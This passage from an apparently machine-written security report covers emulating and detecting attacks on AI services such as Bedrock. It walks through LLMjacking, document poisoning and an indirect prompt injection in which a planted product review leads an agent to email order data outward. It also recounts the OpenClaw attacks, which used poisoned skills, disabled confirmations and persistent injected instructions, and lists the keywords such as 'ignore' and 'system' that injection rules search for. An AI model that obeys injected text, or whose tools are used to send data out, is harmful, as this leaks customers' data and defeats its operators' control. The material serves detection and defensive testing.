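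GuardDuty may also raise an alert. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty expands threat detection coverage* (2020) announced that GuardDuty could read S3's file events directly, without the customer turning them on in CloudTrail. According to AWS's *GuardDuty S3 Protection*, it monitors only buckets in the region where the customer has enabled it. GuardDuty looks for unusual behaviour, so its response to a single upload in a new test account is weak evidence of how it would respond in production.

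To clean up, the team restores the original document and syncs again, because the index keeps the false text until the next sync even if the altered file is deleted. The team then repeats the question. Once the answer is back to 30 days, the team removes the two roles and the test knowledge base but keeps the logs, which it can use to check later versions of the rule.

### Tools for emulation

A team can do all this by hand, but tools save time on setup and cleanup. The main tools differ in how much of an attack they cover and how well they suit a managed model service.

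| Tool | How it works | Use for AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Stratus Red Team (open source) | Builds the resources an attack needs, then runs the attack | Has a technique for calling models on Bedrock |
| MITRE Caldera (open source) | Sends a sequence of attack steps to a program on a target machine | An optional plugin adds attacks on machine-learning models |
| Atomic Red Team (open source) | Supplies small tests for single ATT&CK techniques | Useful for the ordinary cloud steps around a model, such as creating an access key |
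| Mitigant (commercial) | Runs, records and cleans up attacks from a web platform | Covers Bedrock permissions, agents, logging, knowledge bases and LLMjacking |

Stratus Red Team is the simplest free choice for testing a rule on Bedrock model calls. Cybr's *S3 Bucket Backdoor Attack Simulation with Stratus Red Team* describes it as covering AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. According to pkg.go.dev (2024), the October 2024 version called Claude 3 Sonnet by default but let users choose another model, which they would probably need to do now given Sonnet's age. The code also included a form for requesting access to a model, with fields for the company's name and website. LLMjackers had to submit such a request at the time, so a good emulation would reproduce that step and the events it generates.

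Caldera suits cloud services less well. Choi and colleagues explain that it packages each technique as an "Ability", arranges Abilities into an "Adversary", and sends them to an agent installed on the target. Bedrock doesn't give customers a machine to install the agent on. A team would have to install it on its own server and have that server call AWS, which suits an attack that starts from a hijacked web server but adds unnecessary work for one that starts with a stolen key.

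Someone also has to write the attack sequences. MITRE's public library gained only 14 full scenarios between 2019 and 2025, so Choi and colleagues had language models write Caldera sequences from 11 incident reports. With the best of four models, 84% of the steps ran successfully after automatic repairs, but the sequences covered only about half of the techniques in the reports. Someone still has to compare each sequence with the original incident before treating it as a faithful emulation.

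Mitigant claims the widest Bedrock coverage of these four. Its listed objectives include poisoning documents, writing directly to the vector index, and measuring how much an LLMjacker could spend before a billing alert goes off. That last test is useful but the most likely to incur real charges.

### Replaying real incidents at scale

One emulation produces the logs of one attack. To compare many rules, or to test software that investigates alerts, a team needs logs from hundreds of attacks along with the correct answers.

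Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) built such a collection at AWS for *SIR-Bench*, using a framework called Once Upon A Threat. They started with 129 patterns from the company's incident records, after removing customer information. For each pattern, the framework creates the necessary servers, buckets and roles in a controlled AWS environment, then carries out the attack in its original order but over a shorter time. CloudTrail records these actions as it would any others, so the logs are real.

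A language model then wrote variations with different resource names, regions and methods. Security engineers reviewed them all and rejected about 15%, mostly because the sequence was unrealistic or left too little evidence. The final set has 794 cases, of which 475 are attacks and 319 are harmless.

The harmless cases had to look suspicious enough to raise an alert. Begimher and colleagues used cases such as legitimate administration, intentionally public buckets, automated software releases and access by a partner company. The set can therefore be used to test precision as well as recall.

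The researchers used the cases to test AWS's AI agent for investigating alerts. It recognised 97.1% of the attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the harmless cases. The researchers estimated roughly 85–90% and 70–80% for human analysts, but they based those figures on general operational data, not on people working on the same cases.

Some of the results are inconsistent. The figures for the four attack categories imply that the agent dismissed about 69% of the harmless cases, not the reported 73.4%. The researchers also report that the agent made at least five new findings in 68.4% of the attack cases but at least three in only 64.6%. This is impossible because any case with at least five findings also has at least three.

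Attacks also make up 60% of the benchmark. If only one in 100 alerts were a real attack, the same headline error rates would give a precision of under 4%.

The agent did worst on malicious programs running inside servers, because CloudTrail doesn't record what happens there. The benchmark has no category for attacks on AI services, but the method should work for them too, since a framework that can build buckets and roles could presumably also build a knowledge base and replay the Test Kettle exercise with hundreds of different documents.

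### Generating logs with a language model

Replaying attacks takes time and money, so Microsoft researchers tested whether language models could write the logs instead. They gave the models an ATT&CK technique and a description of the attacker's actions, and asked for the log entries those actions would leave.

They tried three methods. The simplest was a series of detailed prompts. Another used three AI agents in a loop, where one wrote the logs, another criticised them and the last suggested improvements. The third used reinforcement learning to reward a model for producing entries close to the real ones.

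To check the first two methods, Microsoft used logs from ten of its own attack simulations and two public collections. One of the collections, ATLASv2, contains logs from ten attacks on two Windows machines and is unrelated to MITRE ATLAS. Microsoft used another language model to assess how many of the real malicious entries had a match in the generated logs, based on the program that ran, the program that started it and the meaning of the command.

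Prompts alone gave inconsistent results. The three-agent loop found many more of the expected entries on every dataset, and reasoning models did best. Reinforcement learning looked promising but needed much more labelled data.

However, the measure allowed loose matches. A generated entry with only a program's name could match a real one with the program's full path, even though a detection rule might depend on that path. Microsoft acknowledges that logs from the agent loop still differed noticeably from real ones in details like these, which limits their use for testing rules. The measure also counted only recall, so a model's score would not drop if it invented events that the attack would never have produced.

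Microsoft's test covered programs running on computers, not calls to a model service. For Bedrock, Splunk's *Aws Bedrock Claude* contains five synthetic sets of prompt-log entries from May 2026, including sets for prompt injection, sensitive data and unusually large prompts. A team can load them into Splunk to check that a rule's query works. Splunk labels the collection with ATT&CK's Process Injection, a technique for hiding code inside another running program that is unrelated to prompt injection. According to the collection's page, none of Splunk's published detections currently use the data for testing.

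Generated logs are best for early drafts of a rule, when an engineer wants many examples quickly. They can't show which events a real account fails to record. If an engineer asked a language model for the log traces of a poisoned document, the model would probably include the PutObject event, and a rule written for that event would pass the test. The same rule would never fire in an account with default settings, because those settings don't record PutObject events.

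## How are attacks through prompts and AI agents detected and emulated?

Most of the rules described so far look for API calls that the caller had no good reason to make. A prompt injection may not involve any such calls. The attacker's text reaches the model inside a request from the retailer's own assistant, so CloudTrail records a valid call by an authorised role. The attack is visible only in the text or in what the agent does after reading it.

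In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the chat. In an indirect one, the model reads the text from another source, such as a website or a database. According to MITRE D3FEND's *Indirect*, the user may never see the text.

### How a product review can make an agent send an email

Suppose the retailer adds customers' product reviews to its knowledge base so that the assistant can say whether a kettle is noisy. It also gives the agent a second function that emails customers a copy of their order. An attacker then posts a review containing an instruction to send order details to an outside address. MITRE D3FEND's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* describes this technique and warns that such text can remain in a company's systems for a long time before an AI reads it.

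| Step | Log | What the log would hold |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker posts the review | The website's own log | A customer account posting a review |
| The publishing system copies the review to the bucket | CloudTrail data events for S3 (off by default) | The usual role uploading a file |
| The knowledge base syncs | CloudTrail management events | A routine sync |
| A customer asks about the kettle, and the agent retrieves the review | CloudTrail data events for Bedrock (off by default) | A query, without its text |
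| The model reads the review and chooses the email function | Prompt log (off by default) | The review, the customer's question, and the model's answer with the recipient's address |
| The function sends the email | Function log | The recipient, if the function's code writes it out |

The attacker never accesses the AWS account. The rule from the Test Kettle exercise doesn't fire either, because the publishing role uploaded the review and the rule ignores that role's uploads.

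Even with every log turned on, an analyst still has to work out why the agent sent the email. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that an ordinary log can show an agent retrieving a web page and later using an email tool, but not whether the recipient came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. In the retailer's case, the analyst could search the prompt log for the recipient's address and find it in the review. That wouldn't work if the model had assembled the address from several pieces. *AgentTracer* (2026) automates the search by finding the sequence of tool calls in an agent's log that carried out the attacker's intention, then tracing it back to the text that started it. Its tests used logs built from two research benchmarks, and those logs are probably tidier than a company's own.

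### Classifiers for prompts and tool outputs

A classifier is a model that gives each piece of text a score for how much it resembles an injection. The company sets a threshold, and the classifier flags any text that scores above it. The retailer could use it to check customers' messages, the documents and records that the agent retrieves, and the model's answers.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 downloadable classifiers on tool outputs, the text that an agent gets back from its functions and searches. The outputs came from AgentDojo, which simulates office work, travel, banking and messaging, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without a language model, which produced 1,872 outputs that were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted published attacks in the same data and repeated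 the calls. In τ-bench, the attacks went into product names, which an outside seller could write.

The table shows six of the classifiers. BIPIA is an older benchmark of emails, tables and programming answers. The recall figures use a separate threshold for each classifier and benchmark, set so that the classifier flags 1% of the harmless text.

| Classifier | Harmless outputs flagged at the default threshold (AgentDojo, τ-bench) | Recall on AgentDojo | Recall on τ-bench | Recall on BIPIA |
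|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0%, 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9%, 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6%, 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5%, 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5%, 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1%, 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A company that chose its classifier by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which misses nearly every attack on AgentDojo. PIGuard was trained on data that included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. It did well even on BIPIA attacks outside its training data, probably because they came in the same kinds of emails and tables. It also gave the maximum score, 1.00, to a tool output that said only that a password had been updated. Horizon-Labs' classifier, which was trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, scored highest on both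 agent simulations, although its training data didn't include the attacks they use.

These recall figures are upper limits. The attacks were fixed texts from public benchmarks, and an attacker who knew which classifier the retailer used could adapt to it. Liu also chose each threshold on the same harmless text used for the test, which a company can't do with future traffic. Liu didn't test closed commercial products, so the results don't include error rates for Bedrock's guardrails or Microsoft's detector.

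Classifiers that detect prompt attacks are especially prone to flagging harmless text about security. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a classifier with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.98 on ordinary test data still flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts about security. No threshold on any of the three classifiers they trained kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging 10% or less of those prompts. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to be difficult, so a shop's customers should set off far fewer false alarms, but the rate could be closer to a third for an assistant that answers questions from a company's own security staff.

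A general-purpose language model can also act as the classifier, but its results depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested one model with four versions of the instructions, and recall on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%. The version with 93% recall flagged nearly every email, including 91% of the harmless ones from BIPIA.

### What these error rates mean for the retailer

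The retailer's assistant makes about 100,000 model calls a day. Suppose a classifier checks one new piece of text per call, and 20 of those texts a day contain an injection. With a false positive rate of 1%, it raises about 1,000 false alerts a day. At Horizon-Labs' AgentDojo recall, it detects about 16 of the 20 injections, so precision is 1.6%. The workload is almost the same as in the earlier base-rate example, which would take at least 21 analysts.

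A 1% false positive rate, which sounds low in a benchmark, is therefore much too high here. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *PromptShield* about Meta's Prompt Guard, which caught 22.8% of attacks in their test. They doubted any model provider would accept a detector that wrongly blocked 3% of harmless use.

The retailer would need a false positive rate of about 0.016%, or one in 6,000, for half of its alerts to be real. Liu's test is too small to show whether any classifier achieves this. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,872 harmless outputs, but a classifier that wrongly flags 0.16% of harmless outputs, enough to raise 160 false alerts a day, would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. Confirming a rate of 0.016% would take about 18,000 harmless texts with no false alerts. The retailer's assistant handles that many in under five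 hours, although someone would have to check that they were harmless.

The retailer could have the classifier block text automatically instead of alerting an analyst, but then its errors would affect customers. If each question involves three checks, a 1% false positive rate affects about 3% of questions, or 1,000 customers a day. Blocking one review would hardly change the assistant's answer, but the assistant can't answer without the order record.

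Checking each review once, before it enters the knowledge base, takes less work. If customers post 500 reviews a day, a 1% false-positive rate produces five false alerts a day, which one person can read. This wouldn't catch injections in customers' messages, but it would cover the route used in the example.

### Rules on the prompt log

A rule on the prompt log can search for fixed words or patterns, as Elastic's rule for leaked credentials does. Injections are harder to find this way because an attacker can keep rewording the same instruction, and customers use many of the same words.

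Soto's *Using Splunk to Develop Local LLM MCP Mitre Atlas Detections* gives an example of a detection rule for models that a company runs on its own computers. The rule groups the log into ten-minute periods and looks for words such as "ignore" and "system", phrases that ask the model to play a role, and certain punctuation marks. It is triggered by a single match or by more than 20 requests in ten minutes.

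The retailer's assistant makes about 700 requests in that time, so the rule would fire in nearly every period. The rule also counts square brackets and braces as suspicious punctuation, although programs routinely use them to pass data such as order records to a model. When it fires, it lists every client address from the period without identifying which one sent the matching text. The rule works in a lab where almost all traffic is test attacks, but a busy application would need a much narrower one.

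The prompt log is more useful after someone has found an attack. Once the retailer knows about the hostile review, it can search the log for the review's text and list every conversation that included it, along with the model's answers. A classifier's alerts would leave out any conversations it missed.

### Rules on what the agent does

The third option is to ignore the wording and check the agent's actions. The retailer's email function should normally write only to the customer who placed the order:

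```
alert when the agent's email function
    sends an order to an address
    that is not on that order
```

This rule catches the hostile review however it is phrased. It also catches model mistakes that involve no attacker. False positives come from customers who ask for a copy at another address. If the agent sends 2,000 emails a day and ten go to a partner or a work account, the rule produces ten false alerts, compared with about 1,000 from the classifier.

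The function's code has to log the order number and the recipient because the rule uses both. The alert fires only after the email has been sent. The retailer could put the same condition in the function itself, so that it blocks the email, and keep the alert to learn about the attempt.

Someone has to write a rule like this for each function, and the rule can't detect an attack that only changes the assistant's answer, such as a review that persuades it to recommend a fraudulent repair service. Classifiers don't reliably detect these attacks either. In Liu's test on BIPIA, a language model used as a judge caught 61% to 69% of the attacks involving code, but only 1% of those that changed how the model answered the user's own question. Another classifier, Sheltron, had nearly the opposite pattern.

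For the retailer, the best starting point is probably a rule for each function that can send data out or change something, plus a classifier on new reviews. A classifier on all traffic could block the clearest cases at a strict threshold, but its alerts would need other evidence to be worth an analyst's time.

### The agent techniques in ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) dates the first agent techniques developed with Zenity to 30 September 2025. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques because it excludes a new type of prompt injection from the same release.

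Four of the 14 cover finding out an agent's configuration, data sources, tools, and the events that activate it. Another four cover lasting changes, such as altering the agent's settings or planting instructions in its memory. The other six cover collecting credentials and data, and sending data out through the agent's tools. The email in the retailer's example is a case of sending data out through a tool. MITRE D3FEND's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* notes that the tool itself may be legitimate.

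An attacker can often carry out one of these techniques in two ways that leave different traces. For example, an intruder with stolen AWS credentials can look up the agent's tools through the API, which leaves events in CloudTrail. A customer can instead ask the agent what it can do, which is recorded only in the prompt log. A company could therefore label a CloudTrail rule with the right technique and still miss attackers who question the agent directly.

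In memory poisoning, the attacker plants an instruction in one conversation, and the agent may act on it weeks later in another. If a detection rule examines each session separately, the agent's action would appear unexplained.

Zenity contributed five more techniques to the first ATLAS update of 2026:

- **AI Agent Clickbait** covers web pages designed to make a browsing agent click a link or copy code.
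- **AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning** covers malicious content placed where an agent's tool will retrieve it.
- **AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting** covers searching connected services, such as SharePoint, for passwords and keys.
- **Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation** covers using an agent's tools to delete files or data.
- **AI Service API** covers attackers who hide their communications in traffic to an AI service. It is based on SesameOp, a backdoor that received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API.

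### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people connect to their files, accounts and messages so that it can carry out tasks without constant supervision. In February, MITRE (2026) mapped four security reports about it to ATLAS techniques, six days after the most recent one:

- **25 January.** A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. They could read stored credentials and, through the chat window, gain full control of the container the agent ran in.
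- **26 January.** Researchers published a poisoned "skill", an add-on for the agent, on a public hub. A hidden prompt in the skill could make the agent run any code on the user's computer.
- **1 February.** A researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could change the agent's settings, turn off its requests for confirmation and give an attacker control of the computer.
- **3 February.** Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a web page to make the agent run a program. The program added lasting instructions to the agent's future prompts, which let the researchers keep sending it commands.

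MITRE combined the four attacks into a graph to find recurring steps. These were direct and indirect prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls the techniques that attackers rely on "chokepoints". A defence at one of these steps could interrupt several attacks.

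For prompt injection, MITRE recommends guardrails and restrictions on tool use when the agent has read untrusted data. For data sent out through a tool, it also recommends human approval. It had no recommendation yet for configuration changes, which were "still under investigation". The retailer is better placed than an OpenClaw user to detect such changes, because CloudTrail records changes to a Bedrock agent's instructions by default, while OpenClaw's settings are in a file on the user's machine.

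The four reports are limited evidence that these three steps are the most likely, because all four came from security researchers and concerned one product over ten days. The recurring steps are the ones researchers found easiest to demonstrate on OpenClaw, and criminals may attack a customer-service agent with two functions differently. It still makes sense to defend against the three steps, since the retailer's hostile review depends on two of them.

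### Tools for emulating prompt attacks

The retailer can emulate an injection using the same cycle as for any other attack, with a test knowledge base and a harmless goal. The planted review could contain an instruction for the agent to email an invented order to a test inbox. The team checks the logs and alerts, as well as whether the agent retrieved the review and sent the email.

MITRE has built tests like this for company chatbots. Cunningham and Dotter explain that the team wrote them as playbooks for Ansible, a tool that runs a list of steps automatically. Users can choose which model to test, so a company could run the same attack before and after a model upgrade. In May, MITRE planned to publish the code and add plugins for Caldera, its emulation tool.

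Soto's lab is for companies that run their own models. It runs four components on one machine: Ollama, which runs a Llama model; an MCP server, which gives the model tools; Promptfoo, which sends the test attacks; and Splunk, which collects the logs. Getting usable logs was a large part of the work. Ollama wrote unstructured text and usually left out the prompts, so Soto installed a particular version and wrote scripts to convert the output. A company that copied the attacks but kept Ollama's normal logging would usually have no prompt text for an injection rule to search.

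The lab led to four example rules, two for Ollama and two for the MCP server. One, for Cost Harvesting, counts log entries that mention processors or memory. It fires at six in an hour, although just loading a model can produce such entries. Soto's article doesn't measure how many attacks the rules catch or how often they fire on normal use.

The simpler *InjectLab* (Howard, 2025) sorts prompt attacks into six tactics and 19 techniques. Each technique has a short test file containing a prompt, the answer a safe model should give, and an example of an unsafe answer. A program copies the prompt to the clipboard, and the tester pastes it into a chatbot and judges the answer. InjectLab doesn't run tests automatically or include ready-made detection rules. Howard describes the project as based more on "structured conjecture" than on formal research, so its 19 techniques are better used as a checklist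 than as a measure of coverage.

### Why one run proves little

If a team deletes a test guardrail twice, CloudTrail should record the same kind of event both times. But a language model can respond differently to identical text because it normally chooses each word partly at random. An agent's behavior can vary even more, since a different choice early on can lead it to retrieve other documents or call other functions. So if the agent ignores the hostile review once, the retailer knows only that the attack doesn't work every time.

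Suppose the agent obeys the review in 20% of conversations. A single test has an 80% chance of showing no problem. If p is the attack's success rate and n is the number of independent runs, the chance of seeing at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten runs the chance is 89%, and with 14 it is just over 95%. Rarer failures take more runs to detect. If 30 runs produce no success, the true rate could still be almost 10%. After 300 runs without a success, it is probably below 1%. Even a 1% rate can be too high for a busy assistant, because if 200 customers a day ask about the kettle, two orders a day would leak.

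Repeated runs also keep the team from overinterpreting a small improvement. If the attack works in 6 of 30 runs before a change to the agent's instructions and 2 of 30 afterwards, the change may have helped, but a difference at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time even if the change had no effect.

The team should count the attack's successes separately from the detection rule's. If the agent sends the email in 12 of 30 runs and the rule fires on all 12, the rule has caught every completed attack. The other 18 runs can't be used to measure its recall, because there was no email to detect. Even 12 out of 12 is limited evidence, since a rule with a true recall of 78% would catch all 12 about one time in 20. The team should also run the same questions with a harmless review, to see whether the rule fires when it shouldn't.

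Repeating an identical test is less useful for a classifier, which normally gives the same text the same score. The team needs many different texts to test the classifier, and also to test the agent, because real attackers revise their wording. MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Crafting* describes attackers repeating and adjusting a prompt until it works consistently. Three hundred clean runs with one review are therefore weak evidence of how the agent will handle a reworded version. The team would learn more from 30 runs of each of ten different reviews, counted separately.

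## Does attack emulation improve detection?

Supporters of attack emulation claim that it finds attacks a company would otherwise miss and that it reduces false positives. The first claim follows almost directly from the method, because a team that carries out a known attack and sees no alert has found a gap in detection. The second claim, which Torkura made in 2024 without figures, doesn't follow from the method and still has little supporting evidence.

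### Why an emulated attack can't measure false positives

An attack emulation in a test account produces almost no events except the attacker's. The account lacks the harmless activity that could trigger a false alarm, such as developers trying new models or an inventory tool listing them.

Suppose a team tests the three versions of the LLMjacking rule by playing an intruder who has stolen a developer's key. The intruder takes all three preparatory steps, then calls a model that the developer has never used and isn't approved for. All three versions raise an alert, so the test doesn't distinguish between them. But in the company's ordinary traffic, version 1 raises 1,000 false alerts a day, version 2 raises 20 and version 3 raises two.

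Emulation therefore provides evidence about a rule's recall, but not about its false positive rate. To estimate that rate, the team has to run the rule on normal activity.

Emulation can increase false positives, because a team that finds a gap usually closes it by widening a rule or adding a new one. For example, extending the guardrail rule to cover edits caught one more attack but added 200 false alerts a year.

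The simplest way to measure false positives is to run a rule over a month of a company's stored production logs and have an analyst check what it flags. This doesn't require an emulated attack. *Credible Threat Detection?* (Virkud, Wang and Bates, 2026) found that contributors to Sigma's public rules keep adjusting them when users report false positives. A benchmark with harmless cases, such as SIR-Bench, can help compare rules, but those cases don't come from the company's own traffic.

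### Coverage by technique and by implementation

The case for attack emulation is stronger if companies' usual way of finding detection gaps misses many of them. Companies often count the ATT&CK techniques covered by at least one rule. Google Cloud's *Monitor threat coverage (MITRE)*, for example, advises analysts to look for techniques that have suitable logs but few or no rules. This finds missing rules but doesn't show whether the existing ones work.

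*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes a finer measure of detection coverage that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense published in September. It divides each technique into implementations, which are the different ways of carrying it out. For example, an attacker can create a scheduled task on Windows with PowerShell, with a command-line program, or by editing the Registry directly. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, its implementation coverage is 2/8, whereas a simple count of techniques would include it as covered.

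The idea applies well to Bedrock, where a caller can send a model a prompt through InvokeModel, Converse, the streaming version of either, or the bedrock-mantle endpoint. If each of these counts as an implementation, Splunk's rule for refused model calls covers one of the five.

MITRE's Detection Coverage Calculator automates the count for rules in Sigma format. It compares the log fields a rule uses with a catalogue of implementations, which MITRE built from ATT&CK and Atomic Red Team with the help of a language model. It also scores each rule's precision and robustness (how hard the rule is to evade).

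The calculator takes precision from a list of standard values for log sources and fields, not from the share of alerts that are real attacks. Two companies with the same rule therefore get the same score, even if one has a hundred times as many false alerts. The calculator also works from the text of the rule, so it can't detect that a company has turned off the relevant log.

The method's field-level data covers Windows Security events and Sysmon, a Windows monitoring tool, but not yet CloudTrail. MITRE's follow-up studies are also about Windows. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* examined 144 Sigma rules for Windows Security logs and concluded that their ATT&CK labels alone don't show the depth or quality of coverage. The Center's second study, on the Chinese state-backed group Volt Typhoon, found that high technique coverage can hide gaps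 in implementation coverage.

These studies show why a company shouldn't rely on labels, but they didn't test whether emulation leads to better rules. A company could use the calculator to quickly compare hundreds of rules with known implementations, then use emulation to check the most important rules against a real log.

### How security products use ATT&CK

Academic research had already found problems with technique counts. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,251 rules from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic as they stood in October 2022. The rules mostly concern endpoints (computers such as laptops and servers).

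| Product | Rules | Techniques covered | Covered by high-risk rules | Covered by high-severity rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 55% | No risk scores | 46% |
| Splunk | 911 | 52% | 25% | No severity scores |
| Elastic | 473 | 48% | 26% | 26% |

Splunk's and Elastic's coverage fell by about half when the researchers counted only high-risk rules, which analysts are more likely to act on. Carbon Black's coverage fell much less when they counted only high-severity rules, but severity and risk are different measures. The researchers also counted a technique as covered whether it had one rule or 142, the most for any technique.

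Full coverage isn't necessarily a good goal, because writing a rule for every technique could make a company's alerts less useful. Of ATT&CK's 191 techniques, 53 had no rule in any of the three products. The researchers judged that 21 of the 53 had no effective detection method, often because a rule would raise too many false positives. Another 13 targeted systems other than endpoints.

Virkud and colleagues also found 37 threats, such as particular malicious programs, that at least two products had rules for. The vendors often labelled the same threat with different techniques, although each label could be a reasonable interpretation. A company comparing two products by technique could therefore see a gap in one product's coverage even though both detect the same attack.

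A team can settle some of these comparisons with an emulation, by running the same attack against both products and seeing which raises an alert. To learn which product raises fewer false alerts, the team would also need to include harmless activity in the test.

### MITRE's tests of commercial products

MITRE has compared security products for years through its ATT&CK Evaluations, in which staff emulate known attacker groups and record what each vendor's product detects. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed earlier rounds in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* and complained that the results left out false-alarm counts and raw logs. Without them, a reader couldn't tell a precise product from one that flagged nearly everything.

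The round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations published in December 2024 tested 19 vendors against two kinds of ransomware and North Korean malware for Macs. William Booth, who ran the evaluations, said that some products detected 100% of the attack activity but had a false positive rate of 90%, according to CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*. Those products would have received a perfect score if the test had included only attacks.

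MITRE ran its first cloud emulation in 2025, as part of a scenario modelled on the criminal group Scattered Spider (MITRE, 2025). The 2025 scenarios covered identity abuse, attacks on cloud systems and espionage, but MITRE doesn't mention attacks on AI services. The scenarios therefore resemble the November 2025 intrusion more closely than the Windows studies do, but the results provide no direct evidence about LLMjacking or prompt injection.

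The 2025 round of MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations included a test in which every action was harmless. Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked at least one of those actions, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*. MITRE also dropped a test on changes to trusted login systems because it was too difficult to distinguish an attacker's actions from an administrator's, so the evaluators couldn't always define a correct alert even with an exact script of the attack.

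Vendors advertise their most flattering results. CrowdStrike (2025) announced 100% detection and no false positives. Sophos also advertises 100% detection, but according to a footnote, its results come from the "Configuration Change" run, which takes place after MITRE has given vendors a day to adjust their products following the first detection test. A score from this later run shows that a vendor can improve its product after seeing a test, which is useful evidence for emulation. But customers need the product to detect attacks that the vendor hasn't just practised on.

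The number of vendors in the evaluation fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025 (Poireault, 2026, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*). Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round, so the results may not represent the market. Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Sophos and others have since joined a rival test by the British company SE Labs, which expects to publish results in January 2027.

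### Reports leave much of the environment open

A faithful emulation needs the attacker's steps and an environment like the victim's. *AutoSUT* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) measured how much of that environment a team can work out from ATT&CK's database. Of the 784 malicious programs and tools listed for enterprise systems, 97.6% had no version number. ATT&CK has a field for a technique's system requirements, but it was empty for all 691 active techniques.

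The researchers then assembled environments for 20 attack campaigns, which needed 139 components such as operating systems, programs and files. ATT&CK supported 34 of these, their software filled in 23 from incomplete information, and an analyst had to choose the other 82 (59%). They also showed that several different environments could match everything ATT&CK recorded about a campaign and run the same attack.

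These figures describe ATT&CK's database, and the original incident reports often contain more detail. Software versions also matter less for a managed model service such as Bedrock, because AWS runs the software. The important unknowns there are more likely to be permissions, endpoints and log settings, which the team can copy from its own production account. A report about an intrusion elsewhere can supply the attacker's steps, but it can't identify the gaps in the retailer's own detection.

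### Attackers who change their procedure

An emulation reproduces one procedure, and a rule that detects it may miss other ways of doing the same thing. For example, a team that replayed the 2024 version of the stolen-key test every week would see Sysdig's rule fire every time but would miss the newer scripts that use Converse.

*Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) describes ARMS, a system meant to write rules for such variants in advance. ARMS takes an existing Sigma rule and searches for related techniques that attackers could use for the same purpose. It discards those that don't apply to the company's systems, then has a language model write rules for the rest, using attack commands from Atomic Red Team as examples.

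ARMS used 50 public rules, mostly for Windows and Linux, to produce 168 to 179 new ones, depending on the language model. The researchers counted 89% to 96% of the new rules as valid variants, with help from a security practitioner and another language model.

They also ran attacks with Caldera on one Windows 10 machine. Between 49 and 55 of the new rules applied to that machine, and at least 94.1% of those detected the attack. This was a fairly easy test if the attacks resembled the Atomic Red Team commands that the language model had used to write the rules. It also does not show how the rules would perform on CloudTrail events.

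Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues don't report a false positive rate, which is a serious omission for a system that turns 50 rules into more than 160. Filtering out rules for systems the company doesn't have helps, but a relevant rule can still fire on an administrator's routine work. If each of 168 new rules raised one false alert a day, and each alert took 10 minutes to investigate, analysts would spend 28 hours a day on false alerts.

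The retailer could do the same on a smaller scale. Once it has a rule for LLMjacking, it can list the other API calls, endpoints and credential types an intruder could use, and emulate each combination. It can also test any new rule on stored logs before enabling it.

### What 30 detections in 30 runs prove

Even if the retailer's rule detects all 30 runs of an attack, its true detection rate could be below 100%. A rule that sometimes misses the attack can still detect 30 runs in a row by chance.

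If the true rate is r and the runs are independent, the chance of detecting all n of them is rⁿ. To find the lowest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set that chance to 5% and solve for r:

r = 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 runs, this gives 0.905. If the true rate were below 90.5%, a perfect result would occur less than 5% of the time, so the retailer can state with 95% confidence that the rate is at least about 90%.

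| Runs, all detected | Lower limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A single miss makes a noticeable difference. With 29 detections in 30 runs, the lower limit falls to 85%.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real attacks. Suppose half of all attacks use InvokeModel and half use Converse, and the rule detects only InvokeModel. If all 30 test runs used InvokeModel, the rule would detect every one but miss half of the real attacks. If the team had picked one of the two calls at random for each run, the chance of detecting all 30 would have been about one in a billion.

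Running one script thirty times mainly shows that the events reach the SIEM and that the rule runs reliably. Running thirty varied attacks gives better evidence about recall, but the 90% figure applies only to the mix the team tested, and nobody knows exactly what mix of methods future attackers will use.

### The strongest case for emulation

Emulation is most valuable when detection has failed without anyone noticing. When a rule never fires, an analyst can't tell from the screen whether there have been no attacks, logging is off, a field is missing or the events never reached the SIEM.

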